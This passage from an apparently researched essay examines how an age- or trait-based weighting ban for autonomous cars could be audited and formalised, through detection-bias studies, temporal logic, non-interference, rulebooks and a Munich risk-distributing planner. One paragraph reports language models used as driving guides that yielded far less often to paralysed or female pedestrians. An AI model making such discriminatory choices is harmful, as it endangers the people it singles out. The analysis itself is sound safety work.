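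Old age has received even less attention, although it is one of the German commission's main concerns. Li and colleagues put eighty-year-olds and thirty-year-olds in the same adult category because they considered exact ages too hard to judge from a vehicle's camera. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) has a category for older people, but it starts at 50 and relies on the first author's judgement of who looks that old.

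End-to-end policies are harder to audit in this way because they don't have to output boxes that can be counted. The closest evidence concerns general-purpose language models, which some researchers want to use to guide driving. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of 3,157 real scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, then added one detail about the pedestrian. Qwen-3 chose to stop in 92 percent of scenes when gender was not mentioned, 61 percent when the pedestrian was female, and 10 percent when the pedestrian was paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped 95 percent of the time for paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6 percent of the time for every other disability category. GPT-4o showed only small differences.

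This is closer to direct discrimination than to a detection gap, since the description given to the model includes the pedestrian and the model reacts to a stated characteristic. Part of the effect may come from a bad prediction, such as that a paralysed person is unlikely to step into the road. Yoldas and colleagues also tested models on photographs. They could not find pictures that differed only in the person, so they asked each model to guess the pedestrian's characteristics and compared its decisions across those guesses. This method is weaker because the surroundings can distort the results. Most of the models were small, and none was driving a car.

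Manufacturers' systems are largely missing from the research. According to Georgia Tech, Wilson and colleagues could not examine the industry's models or training data because neither is public. A King's College London press release quotes a researcher who was "quite sure" that carmakers' systems have the same problems because they are usually built on the same open-source software. That is plausible for the detection of children, but it remains an inference, and King's also vouched for the skin-tone finding in the same release.

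Production cars have trouble with some pedestrians. In 2026 the German motoring club ADAC tested emergency braking at night with a child in reflective clothing. Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* (2026) reports that the systems often recognised the child too late or not at all. When the child ran out from behind a parked car, most of the cars did not brake in time. Auto Świat's *Założył odblaski i "zniknął" dla aut. Nawet nie próbowały hamować* attributes the failures to the clothing, so the test is weak evidence about age, but it shows that a car can fail to respond to someone a human driver would notice.

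### From a missed image to a collision

The detection audits score single images, but a car receives many images per second, so a miss rate of 44 percent does not mean that the car hits 44 percent of children.

Suppose the software checks ten images a second and starts to brake as soon as it finds the pedestrian in one of them. At 50 km/h, every missed image costs 1.4 metres. The car can stop within 16.2 metres if the first image is enough, so a pedestrian who comes into view 20 metres ahead leaves room for two misses. A third causes a collision. If each image is an independent attempt with miss rate *m*, and the car has *n* images in which to find the person, the probability of a collision is

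$$P = m^n$$

With the average miss rates from Li and colleagues, rounded to 24 percent for adults and 44 percent for children, the risk that the car misses the pedestrian on every attempt is 1 percent for adults and 9 percent for children. If the pedestrian comes into view at 30 metres, the car has ten attempts, and both risks are close to zero.

But successive images are not independent. They show the same person in the same clothes and nearly the same light and posture, so a detector that fails once will often fail again. Assume that it never finds 3 percent of adults and 10 percent of children before it is too late, and that its remaining misses are independent. These two percentages are invented, and the miss rate in a single image is the same as before. The collision risks are then much higher, as the last two columns show:

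| Pedestrian comes into view at | Images available | Adult, independent misses | Child, independent misses | Adult, some never found | Child, some never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 m | 1 | 24% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| 18 m | 2 | 6% | 19% | 8% | 23% |
| 20 m | 3 | 1% | 9% | 4% | 15% |
| 30 m | 10 | 0% | 0.03% | 3% | 10% |

Whether more images help therefore depends on why the detector failed. If a child is far away, she looks larger as the car approaches, and the detector will probably find her while there is still time to stop. It will probably also find a pedestrian in time if a lamp post hides them only for a moment. If the detector failed because of reflective clothing or a type of wheelchair that never appeared in training, ten images may be no better than one. If a child runs out from behind a parked car, the detector may have only one or two images in which to find her.

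Tracking software links detections from successive images and can keep a person on the object list through a few misses, which protects people the detector has already found. But a tracker may also require several detections in a row before it adds a person to the list, to prevent the car from braking for shadows. If it requires three, and misses are independent, it takes 5.3 images on average to confirm an adult and 10.7 to confirm a child. At 50 km/h, the car travels an extra 7.4 metres before it reacts to a child than to an adult, so tracking in this design widens the gap in collision risk.

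### What reduces the gap

Developers can give more weight to errors on a group that is rare in the training data. Wilson and colleagues counted errors on darker-skinned people three times as heavily. At the strict overlap setting, precision rose from 53.5 to 58.3 percent for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 percent for lighter-skinned people. Both groups gained, but the gap shrank only from 6.3 to 5.1 points, a change about as large as the variation between training runs.

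More data from the right setting can help too. Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained the smaller YOLOv12 further on images of pedestrians in European cities. At a threshold of 0.25, a hidden left ankle then raised the miss rate by 21 points instead of 33. However, the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 4 to 8 points, and at this threshold the overall miss rate rose from 20 to 23 percent. A developer who checked only one kind of gap would have missed the other changes. In the work on faces, Moussi and colleagues found that leaving Black people out of the training data increased the disparity more than leaving out any other ethnic group. Who appears in the data therefore matters, but balancing the data does not increase the number of pixels a distant child occupies in an image.

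Lowering the detection threshold greatly reduces the number of missed pedestrians. Before the extra training, the smaller YOLOv12 missed 31 percent of pedestrians at a threshold of 0.5, 20 percent at 0.25 and 6 percent when it kept every guess. For the larger version, the disadvantage of people standing with their legs together fell from 15 points to 5 over the same range. Keeping every guess would make a car brake constantly, so a more practical design would lower the threshold only for small shapes close enough to be in danger. None of the detection audits measured what this would do for children or how many false alarms it would cause.

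Additional sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. If a camera misses 24 percent of adults and 44 percent of children, and a second sensor independently misses 10 percent of each, the two together miss 2.4 and 4.4 percent, which reduces the gap from 20 points to 2. A thermal camera registers body heat and does not need daylight, and *LTV-YOLO* (2026) proposes a thermal detector specifically for young pedestrians in bad conditions. Lidar provides its own light, so darkness and skin tone should affect it less. But it probably also has an age gap, because a child of 1.10 metres with an adult's proportions reflects about 40 percent as many laser points as an adult at the same distance. The detection audits by Wilson, Li, Khoshkdahan and their colleagues all used camera images, so they cannot show how large that gap is.

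A manufacturer can also reduce the harm without improving detection, by making the car drive more slowly. At 30 km/h instead of 50, the car in the example needs 6.8 metres to stop. If a child comes into view 18 metres ahead, the car has 14 images in which to detect her instead of 2, which nearly eliminates the risk from independent misses. If the car never detects her, it will still hit her, but at the lower speed.

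## Writing the ban as a formal property

An engineer can prove that a shuttle stops within 16.2 metres because that requirement is already a formula. The weighting ban is written in ordinary language, and engineers could translate it into several different formulas. Some cars would break the ban under one formula but comply with it under another.

### How a traffic rule becomes a formula

German drivers must stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated this rule and others for motorways into metric temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold at which times. They started from the statute and court decisions, restated each rule in plain language so that lawyers could check it, and defined every term by quantities a computer can evaluate.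 With the names of the terms shortened, the distance rule is

$$\mathbf{G}\Big(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{in front} \wedge \neg\,\mathbf{O}_{[0,t_c]}\big(\text{cut-in} \wedge \mathbf{P}(\neg\,\text{cut-in})\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{safe distance}\Big)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | At every moment of the recording |
| ∧, ¬, ⇒ | And, not, if … then |
| O with the interval [0, *t_c*] | At least once in the last *t_c* seconds |
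| P | At the previous moment |
| same lane, in front | The other vehicle shares a lane with the car and is ahead of it |
| cut-in | The other vehicle is moving into the car's lane |
| safe distance | The gap is larger than *d*, defined below |

A cut-in that is happening now but wasn't happening a moment ago has just begun. So the formula means that whenever a vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and did not start to cut in during the last *t_c* seconds, the car must keep a safe distance. The team set *t_c* to three seconds, which gives a driver time to restore a gap that somebody else has closed. The safe distance is

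$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_o^2}{2b_o} + 0.3\,v$$

where *v* and *b* are the car's speed and strongest braking, and *v_o* and *b_o* those of the vehicle ahead. With the team's values of 10 and 10.5 m/s² for braking, two vehicles travelling at 100 km/h need a gap of 10.2 metres. A computer checked the formula against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, one at a time, and 63 percent complied.

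Many traffic rules have the form "always, if the premise holds, the conclusion holds". *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) puts exceptions into the premise, so its ban on overtaking on the right does not apply in an acceleration lane or in dense traffic. Formalizing rules also exposes gaps in the law. The paper reports that German law requires cars to merge in turn where a lane ends, but does not make this an exception to the right of way on the main carriageway, so the two rules contradict each other.

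The weighting ban fits the same form, with "harm is unavoidable" as the premise and "no weighting" as the conclusion. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) offers a simple way to classify such a rule. It turns the UK Highway Code into 313 machine-readable rules, each with a context (standard or emergency) and with actions marked "must" or "should". Under this scheme, the EU's ban would be an emergency "must" and its sentence on vulnerability an emergency "should". Collenette, Dennis and Fisher consider the choice between a conflicting "must" and "should" straightforward.

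Researchers have less practice formalizing rules about pedestrians. Esterle and colleagues leave out all rules that involve pedestrians or cyclists. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, covers stop signs, traffic lights and right of way, but also leaves out rules that involve pedestrians or cyclists.

### When harm counts as unavoidable

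Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state" for a situation in which every manoeuvre still open to a vehicle ends in a collision. Let *s* be the present positions and speeds of everyone, *m* a manoeuvre, *ξ(t; s, m)* the situation *t* seconds into it, and *C* the set of situations in which the car is touching something. Then *s* is an inevitable collision state if

$$\forall m\ \exists t \ge 0:\ \xi(t; s, m) \in C$$

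which means that for every manoeuvre there is a time at which the car hits something. Under the assumptions about brakes and tyres used earlier, a car travelling at 50 km/h enters such a state when a pedestrian steps out less than 11.6 metres ahead and stays in its path.

The ban needs a narrower condition, because it concerns only danger to life, and only cases where the car's choice determines who is in danger. Let *qᵢ(s, m)* be the probability that manoeuvre *m* kills person *i*, and *ε* a threshold. In a scene with two people, the condition is

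$$\forall m\ \exists i:\ q_i(s,m) \ge \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall i\ \exists m:\ q_i(s,m) < \varepsilon$$

Every manoeuvre endangers somebody, but for each person there is a manoeuvre that would spare them. Where the ban applies depends on the risk threshold *ε*. If *ε* is one in a billion, the ban would apply to nearly all driving near other people. If *ε* is 10 percent, the ban would not protect a 25-year-old whom the car could hit at 50 km/h, because his risk of death is only about 5 percent.

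Requiring certainty would be worse. Naumov and Yew define a dilemma as a situation in which every available strategy forces a particular outcome from a list, and no shorter list would cover every strategy. An agent who can only go left and kill Alice, or right and kill Bob, faces a dilemma. If the agent also has a third option that leaves who dies to chance, there is no dilemma. This definition suits a theory of conscious choice, but it would be a poor premise for the ban. A car that could brake between two pedestrians, and might hit either, would face no dilemma, so the ban would leave it free to steer deliberately into the older one.

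Whether something is avoidable can also depend on how far ahead the software plans. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that is overtaking a long truck when it reaches a no-overtaking sign, with no room to finish or drop back. The car would have returned to its lane in time if its planner had reacted as soon as the sign came within sensor range. The premise should therefore refer to what the car can physically do, not to the manoeuvres its planner considered. Otherwise a manufacturer could change when the ban applies by changing the planner.

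Borderline cases will remain because nobody can calculate *qᵢ* exactly. A project in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) formalised 111 German rules for motorway driving and handled vague terms by writing each rule twice, once to detect certain compliance and once to detect certain violation. A regulator could treat "unavoidable" similarly and apply the ban unless the car can certainly spare everyone. The added restriction would be small because, in doubtful cases, the car would lose only the option of giving a child extra room by putting an adult at greater risk, and only in the last second or so before a possible crash.

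### Four formulas for "no weighting"

The rule's conclusion is harder to write than its premise. Let *x* describe the scene apart from anyone's personal characteristics: the road, everyone's position and speed, and whether they are walking, cycling or driving. Let *a* stand for those characteristics, and *π(x, a)* for the manoeuvre the policy chooses.

The simplest reading is that no protected trait may be among the inputs. The policy is then a function π: X → M from scenes to manoeuvres, and *a* is not one of its arguments. An inspector can check this from a list of the software's inputs.

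Non-interference allows the software to receive the trait but not to let it affect the choice:

$$\pi(x,a) = \pi(x,a') \quad \text{for every scene } x \text{ and all traits } a, a'$$

A policy that never receives *a* satisfies this property automatically, provided that *x* contains no information about *a*. The reverse doesn't hold, because a policy can receive someone's age and not use it.

Counterfactual fairness asks what would have happened if the same person had been of another age, including everything that age would have changed. This requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each fact about the scene arises from others. An invented one for walking speed, in metres per second, is

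$$V = 1.7 - 0.012\,A + E$$

where *A* is age and *E* covers everything else, such as being in a hurry. If a 75-year-old walks at 0.8 m/s, then *E* is 0. Keeping *E* and setting her age to 25 gives 1.4 m/s, and the model then recalculates where she would be. With *Xₐ(e)* for the scene that the model produces from trait *a* and background factors *e*, the condition is

$$\pi(X_a(e),\,a) = \pi(X_{a'}(e),\,a') \quad \text{for all } e, a, a'$$

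The last reading is about results. Let *R_g* be the average risk to a member of group *g* over all the scenes a fleet encounters. Equal risk within a tolerance *τ* means

$$|R_g - R_h| \le \tau \quad \text{for any two groups } g \text{ and } h$$

and "risk" can mean the risk of being hit or of dying.

| Reading | What would show a violation |
|---|---|
| No trait among the inputs | Documentation or code that lists age or another trait as an input |
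| Non-interference | Two runs of one scene that differ only in a trait and end in different manoeuvres |
| Counterfactual fairness | An accepted causal model, and a different manoeuvre in the scene it predicts for the same person with another trait |
| Equal risk | Statistics from many scenes in which the groups' risks differ by more than *τ* |

### Five cars at one crossing

A 75-year-old woman and a 25-year-old man step off the kerb together, she at 0.8 m/s and he at 1.4 m/s. Two seconds later, she is 1.6 metres out, in the path of a car, and he is 2.8 metres out, in the oncoming lane. The car can no longer stop in time and can only brake in its lane or swerve. If it brakes, it has a 95 percent probability of hitting her. If it swerves, it has a 90 percent probability of hitting him, which is lower because he is faster and slightly more likely to get clear. Either collision would happen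 at 50 km/h. At that speed, Monfort and Mueller's formula gives her a 20 percent risk of death and him a 5 percent risk. All the other figures in this example are invented.

Five cars with different software could arrive at this crossing:

- The lane-keeper brakes in its lane whatever happens.
- The coin-tosser receives everyone's estimated age so that it can drive gently past care homes, but it chooses at random when harm is unavoidable.
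- The speed planner receives positions and speeds, and picks the manoeuvre least likely to hit anyone, so it swerves towards the man.
- The camera network has no input called "age", but it has learned to steer towards people who look old.
- The equaliser uses age to give both people the same risk of death. It swerves towards the man about four times in five, which leaves each of them with a risk of 3.6 percent.

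The table gives the verdicts, with a tolerance of three percentage points for equal risk, as if this scene recurred many times.

| Car | No trait among inputs | Non-interference | Counterfactual fairness | Equal risk of being hit | Equal risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeper | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail (95% her, 0% him) | Fail (19%, 0%) |
| Coin-tosser | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass (48%, 45%) | Fail (10%, 2%) |
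| Speed planner | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail (0%, 90%) | Fail (0%, 5%) |
| Camera network | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail (95%, 0%) | Fail (19%, 0%) |
| Equaliser | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail (18%, 73%) | Pass (4%, 4%) |

Banning the input gives the wrong result in the two clearest cases. It permits the camera network, which picks its victim by age, and prohibits the coin-tosser because it has information that the law allows it to use in ordinary traffic.

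The coin-tosser's failure under counterfactual fairness is more surprising. At 25, the woman would have walked as fast as the man and left the car's path, so the car would have braked without facing a forced choice. Her age therefore changed the manoeuvre, but only by changing where she was. Only the lane-keeper passes this test, because all the other cars react to where people are. A regulator could repair the definition by listing effects of age that a car may respond to, such as walking speed. But if speed and position stay fixed while age changes, the repaired definition is very close to non-interference. It would also still need a causal model that manufacturers and courts agree on.

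The equal-risk-of-death test has the opposite defect. The only car that passes drives at the man four times out of five because he is young, which the ban forbids. Unlike the other tests, it detects that a fleet of lane-keeping cars will hit slow walkers like the woman more often, but that is indirect discrimination, which the ban does not cover.

Non-interference best matches the behaviour reading of the ban. It permits the coin-tosser, the lane-keeper and the speed planner, and rules out both cars that choose by age. Its weakness is that the result depends on which facts count as *x* and which as *a*. A manufacturer that classified height and posture as *x* could base a forced choice on them and still pass. A regulator would have to publish that division before anyone could test against the formula.

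### Why one drive cannot show a breach

At this crossing, the lane-keeper and the camera network both brake in their lane and probably hit the woman. A recording of the crash would look the same for either car, although only the camera network selected her because of her age.

A monitor can check the distance rule during a drive because that rule is a trace property, meaning each run of the system complies or fails on its own. Non-interference is a condition on pairs of runs. It comes from computer security, where *a* is a secret, such as a password, and the formula guarantees an outsider learns nothing about the secret from the program's output. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the name "hyperproperty" for conditions on whole sets of runs. As *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) explains, they class non-interference as 2-safety because two finite runs can demonstrate a violation.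 A single run never can, as *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) also notes.

Driving complicates the comparison because a car's manoeuvre changes what it encounters next. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (2020) gives a version for systems that run continuously, which requires the outputs of any two runs to match for as long as their inputs do. If two cars face scenes that are identical except for the pedestrians, the first difference in steering or braking is the breach, and later differences are not further evidence of one.

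The coin-tosser ignores age but still violates the simple formula, because two runs can end differently even when the scene is the same. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) describes a weaker condition for such programs: for any two runs, there must be a third with the ordinary inputs and output of one and the secret of the other. No fixed number of runs can refute this condition, because the required third run might exist outside that set. The condition is also too weak for the ban. A car that hit whichever of two people was older 99 times in 100, and the younger one once, would satisfy it because each person could still be hit at either age.

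A better version for driving compares probabilities:

$$P(m \mid x, a) = P(m \mid x, a') \quad \text{for every manoeuvre } m$$

Checking this takes many runs of each scene. Engineers can instead feed the same random numbers to both runs and treat those numbers as part of *x*, so that two runs are again enough to show a difference.

To produce the second run that the crash recording lacks, an accident investigator therefore needs the recorded inputs, the exact version of the software and a way to rerun it with a different age.

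### Rankings and obligations

"Life before property" has a different logical form, because it ranks outcomes. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) presents a format for such rankings, developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each rule scores every possible course of events by how badly it violates the rule, with 0 for full compliance. The rules are ordered by priority, though some pairs may be unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, wherever it violates a rule more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. If the rule against harming people ranks above the rule against damaging property, the car will hit any number of parked cars to avoid hitting one pedestrian.

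The order of the rules can determine which vehicle the car hits. In one experiment, the team made the planner register two vehicles that suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 metres to stop and a collision was certain. With a single rule to minimise impact speed, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic. The experiment tested the planner's choices in a few set scenes and did not prove how it would behave in every scene.

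The weighting ban cannot be one more rule in the book, because a rule scores one course of events at a time and the ban compares two. It has to be a condition on the rules:

$$r(\xi, a) = r(\xi, a') \quad \text{for every rule } r \text{ and course of events } \xi$$

If every rule satisfies this, the ranking of outcomes cannot depend on *a* either, since it is calculated entirely from the rules' scores. This holds for any order of priorities, which matters for methods like *ScenicRules* (2026), in which an algorithm swaps the priorities of groups of rules until the ranking fits human preferences. Even if the humans preferred to spare the young, reordering rules that ignore age could not make the ranking depend on age.

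An innocent-looking rule can fail the condition. As one way to minimise harm, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring a collision by the kinetic energy it transfers to human bodies. A car that throws someone forward at 50 km/h transfers about 7.7 kilojoules to an 80 kg person and about 2.9 to a 30 kg child, so a planner choosing between them to minimise this energy would hit the child. Scoring by impact speed, as the team did in its experiment, avoids this problem.

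Ties are a further risk. If the car would hit either of two people at the same speed, the rules against harm score both outcomes equally, and something else decides. The team proves that adding a rule at the bottom of the rulebook never reverses an existing strict preference. A manufacturer could therefore follow every rule in a national rulebook and add a last rule that favours younger people. That rule would only break ties, but it could decide which of two people the car hits, so the ban has to cover the manufacturer's additions as well as the shared rules.

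Formalising the ranking can also settle a question that the law left open. Naumov and Yew express the German priority for life by counting the people each action is certain to kill beyond the unavoidable minimum. If four actions would kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, the counts are 0, 4, 0 and 2, and the car must choose an action with a count of 0. This puts life before property, but it also requires the car to kill one person instead of three, a requirement on which the German commission could not agree.

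A controller can rank rules without guaranteeing that the ranking is always followed. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, sort driving rules into safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency, and penalise violations much more heavily in the higher tiers. The controller replans ten times a second and records how far it departs from each rule. In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenes, its average compliance with safety and traffic rules was almost the same as the human drivers'. But a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a small safety violation, so the team describes the priorities as a bias. The records would help an investigator find out which rule the car broke in a crash, but not whether the victim's age affected its decision.

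Obligations need another kind of logic. In temporal logic, whatever always holds is true now, whereas a car can have a duty and fail to fulfil it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, use a deontic logic, which is a logic of obligations and permissions. Its main formula,

$$\odot[\alpha\ \text{cstit}: A]$$

means that agent *α* ought to see to it that *A* is true. The abbreviation "cstit" stands for "Chellas sees to it", after the logician Brian Chellas. The formula holds if all of the agent's optimal actions guarantee *A*, whatever anybody else does. An action is optimal if no other available action is better regardless of what the others do.

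If *A* is "the car does not hit the vehicle ahead", the obligation lapses once that collision is inevitable, because no action can then guarantee *A*. The logic can also express conditional obligations, so it could represent a duty, starting when harm becomes unavoidable, not to assign weights to people. But *A* describes one course of events, so it can't express the ban's comparison between two runs.

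Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote a model checker, a program that examines all possible runs of a system, and applied it to a controller for joining and leaving a motorway. The controller was a diagram with a few named states, not a neural network. At first, in every state where a collision was possible, the checker found no obligation to avoid one at the next step, because another driver could always crash into the car. After they added a second car that usually avoids collisions and gave yielding a high value, the checker found the obligation in the state where the outcome still depended on yielding. The checker establishes that a system has an obligation, not that the system fulfils it.

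In this logic, obligations follow from the values that designers assign to outcomes. If they assign higher values to outcomes in which young people survive, the car is obliged to spare the young, and the model checker will confirm that obligation. As with rulebooks, the value of an outcome must therefore not change when only someone's age does.

### Changing an age in a camera image

Non-interference is easy to apply to a planner that reads an object list, because an engineer can change a person's age from 75 to 25 and leave the rest of the entry alone. A camera network receives an image *o* = *g(x, a)*, which combines the scene *x* with the person's traits *a*. To test the formula, an engineer needs a second image with a different *a* and the same *x*.

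Such an image hardly exists for age. Changing the woman's hair and skin is possible but tests little. At 20 metres, a head 23 centimetres high is only about 12 pixels high in the camera from the earlier detection example, too few to show wrinkles. At that distance, she looks old mostly because of her posture and the way she walks.

Changing her posture changes her shape. If she stands 1.55 metres tall with a stoop and 1.65 metres without, a network that judges distance by size will place her 1.3 metres further away when she stoops, and the car may brake later. If posture belongs to *a*, this is a breach, even though it results from an error in judging distance rather than a bias about age. If posture belongs to *x*, the engineer should not have changed it. Changing her walk is worse, because a longer stride takes her to a different position, and position clearly belongs to *x*. If the car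 then chooses another manoeuvre, nobody can tell from the two runs whether it responded to her age or to where she was going.

Holding movement fixed creates its own difficulty. The formula covers *every* combination of scene and trait, including a toddler who walks at an adult's pace and a ninety-year-old who sprints. A network may behave oddly when it sees such people, but that harms nobody if they don't exist. A usable version of the formula has to be limited to plausible combinations:

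$$\pi(g(x,a)) = \pi(g(x,a')) \quad \text{whenever both } (x,a) \text{ and } (x,a') \text{ could occur}$$

This excludes many comparisons between children and adults, because few of their movements match. More comparisons remain between 25-year-olds and 75-year-olds, since some older people walk quickly and some younger people walk slowly. But these people are unusual for their age, and a network that treats them alike may still treat a typical 75-year-old differently from a typical 25-year-old.

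Engineers can avoid the problem by applying the formula to the object list that perception produces instead of to the image. In a modular stack, this checks the planner completely and leaves detection for a separate test. But if the planner also receives learned embeddings, those may still encode the person's original age after engineers edit the object list.

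## Enforcing the ban in a learned policy and proving that it holds

Non-interference requires that a change of age alone not change the manoeuvre in a forced choice. A manufacturer can try to achieve this by limiting the software's inputs, shaping what the network learns, leaving the choice to a planner with a readable cost formula, or adding a separate layer that can override the network. Proving compliance is harder, and existing proofs concern networks far smaller than those that drive cars.

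### Withholding the label

If engineers delete the age field from the object list, the planner never receives an explicit age, and an inspector can confirm this from the documentation. However, a network that receives images or embeddings can still infer age from them. Yoldas and colleagues used a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to describe 3,346 street scenes. It mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times, although the researchers had asked about movement and told it to use only the word "pedestrian". They could delete the mentions of gender because the model had written them down. A driving network outputs a path, so nobody would notice a similar inference.

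Engineers can try to remove age information from an embedding by training a second network to predict people's ages from it and penalising the perception network whenever the prediction is right. If the second network ends up failing, that doesn't prove the information is gone, because a larger network, or one that receives several images in a row, might still recover it. The method can also remove useful information, because posture and height indicate age but also help in estimating how far away somebody is.

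Another option is to withhold the age label only in a forced choice, since the vehicle may use age to take extra care in ordinary traffic. Once a collision becomes unavoidable, the software could replace everybody's age with the same default value. If the planner calculates each decision from scratch, the label then cannot affect the choice. But many driving networks have a memory that may still contain the ages they received a second earlier. For these networks, the manufacturer would have to run a second copy that never received any ages and let it take over. The test for whether a collision is unavoidable would also have to ignore age.

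### The Munich planner

The ban is easiest to enforce in a hand-written planner, where engineers choose every term of the cost formula. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes such a planner, built at the Technical University of Munich to distribute risk fairly among road users. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), develops it further.

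Ten times a second, the planner generates a set of possible paths for the next two seconds and estimates the risk that each path poses to each person. A neural network predicts where the other road users will go, based on a map and their movements so far. Its prediction is a spread of probability around the most likely position, from which the planner calculates the probability *p* of a collision at each moment. It multiplies this by the expected harm *H*, a number from 0 to 1, and takes the highest value along the path as the person's risk:

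$$R = \max_t \; p_t H_t$$

Harm is the probability that the collision causes at least a serious injury. The team estimated it from American crash data:

$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = c_1\,\Delta v + c_{\text{area}} - c_0, \qquad \Delta v = \frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,u$$

Here *Δv* is the change in speed of a road user of mass *m₁* in a collision with one of mass *m₂*. Their relative speed, *u*, depends on both speeds and the angle between their directions of travel. The constants *c* come from the crash data, with one set for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. *c_area* depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by 47.6 km/h and the car's by 2.4 km/h.

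The team deliberately left age and gender out of the harm model, so the injury estimate does not weight people by age. However, a planner that estimated each pedestrian's mass would still respond slightly to physical constitution, because the change of speed for a 30 kg child would be 49.0 km/h instead of 47.6. Using one standard mass for all pedestrians would prevent this.

The planner combines the individual risks into a single cost for each path:

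$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

| Principle | How the planner calculates it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes, *J_B* | Average risk of everyone in the scene | Lowers total risk |
| Equality, *J_E* | Average difference between two people's risks | Spreads risk evenly |
| Maximin, *J_M* | Greatest possible harm to anyone, raised to a power *k* | Avoids the worst injury, however unlikely |
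| Responsibility, *J_R* | Sum of each person's risk times a factor *r* from 0 to just under 1 | Gives less weight to people who caused the danger |

In ordinary driving, the planner penalises discomfort and slow progress. It also rejects any path whose risk exceeds a fixed maximum, as long as another path stays below it. If none does, the planner ignores comfort and progress and chooses the path with the least risk.

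The principles can disagree. Suppose a car is driving between a cyclist and a truck and has two possible paths, with these invented values:

| | Path A, close to the cyclist | Path B, slower and closer to the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 0.008 |
| Average | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Difference | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Greatest harm | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Path A is better under the Bayes principle, while path B is better under equality and maximin. Geisslinger set the weights by asking 247 people nine questions about how to distribute risk. Their answers gave 0.53 for Bayes, 0.35 for maximin and 0.12 for equality. With these weights and *k* = 8, path A scores 0.0052 and path B 0.0039. The lower score is preferred, so the car moves towards the truck. The participants were not a representative sample, and another group might have chosen differently.

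*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner. According to a later paper on planning, the objection was that the team took some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The dissertation accepts that every principle gives strange results when used alone, and combines them for that reason. But the weights then determine the outcome in hard cases, and only a public decision could give those weights any authority.

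### What the simulations showed

Geisslinger ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. The table shows the total estimated harm from the collisions that occurred, counting pedestrians and cyclists among the other road users.

| Planner | Own vehicle | Other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
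| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Own risk only | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner cuts total harm by almost half. The combined planner hardly lowers the total further, but it more than halves the harm to pedestrians and cyclists while slightly increasing the harm to its own passengers. Its results are also very close to those of the planner that only minimises average risk, so these figures only weakly support the more complicated formula. No collision can add more than 1 to a person's harm, so the drop from 3.41 to 1.50 may come from only a few accidents.

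The maximum acceptable risk had a larger effect. With a limit of one in 100,000, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. A limit of one in a million was slightly worse (12.73), probably because the other road users followed fixed tracks and did not react to a slow or stationary car.

For the same reason, the team could not test the responsibility principle. The planner would work out where each road user could go without breaking a traffic rule, and treat anyone outside that area as responsible for a collision there. Children run into the road without looking more often than adults do, so the rule would tend to protect them less, although German law requires drivers to take special care around them. This is not a weighting by age, because the planner would treat adults who ran out the same way.

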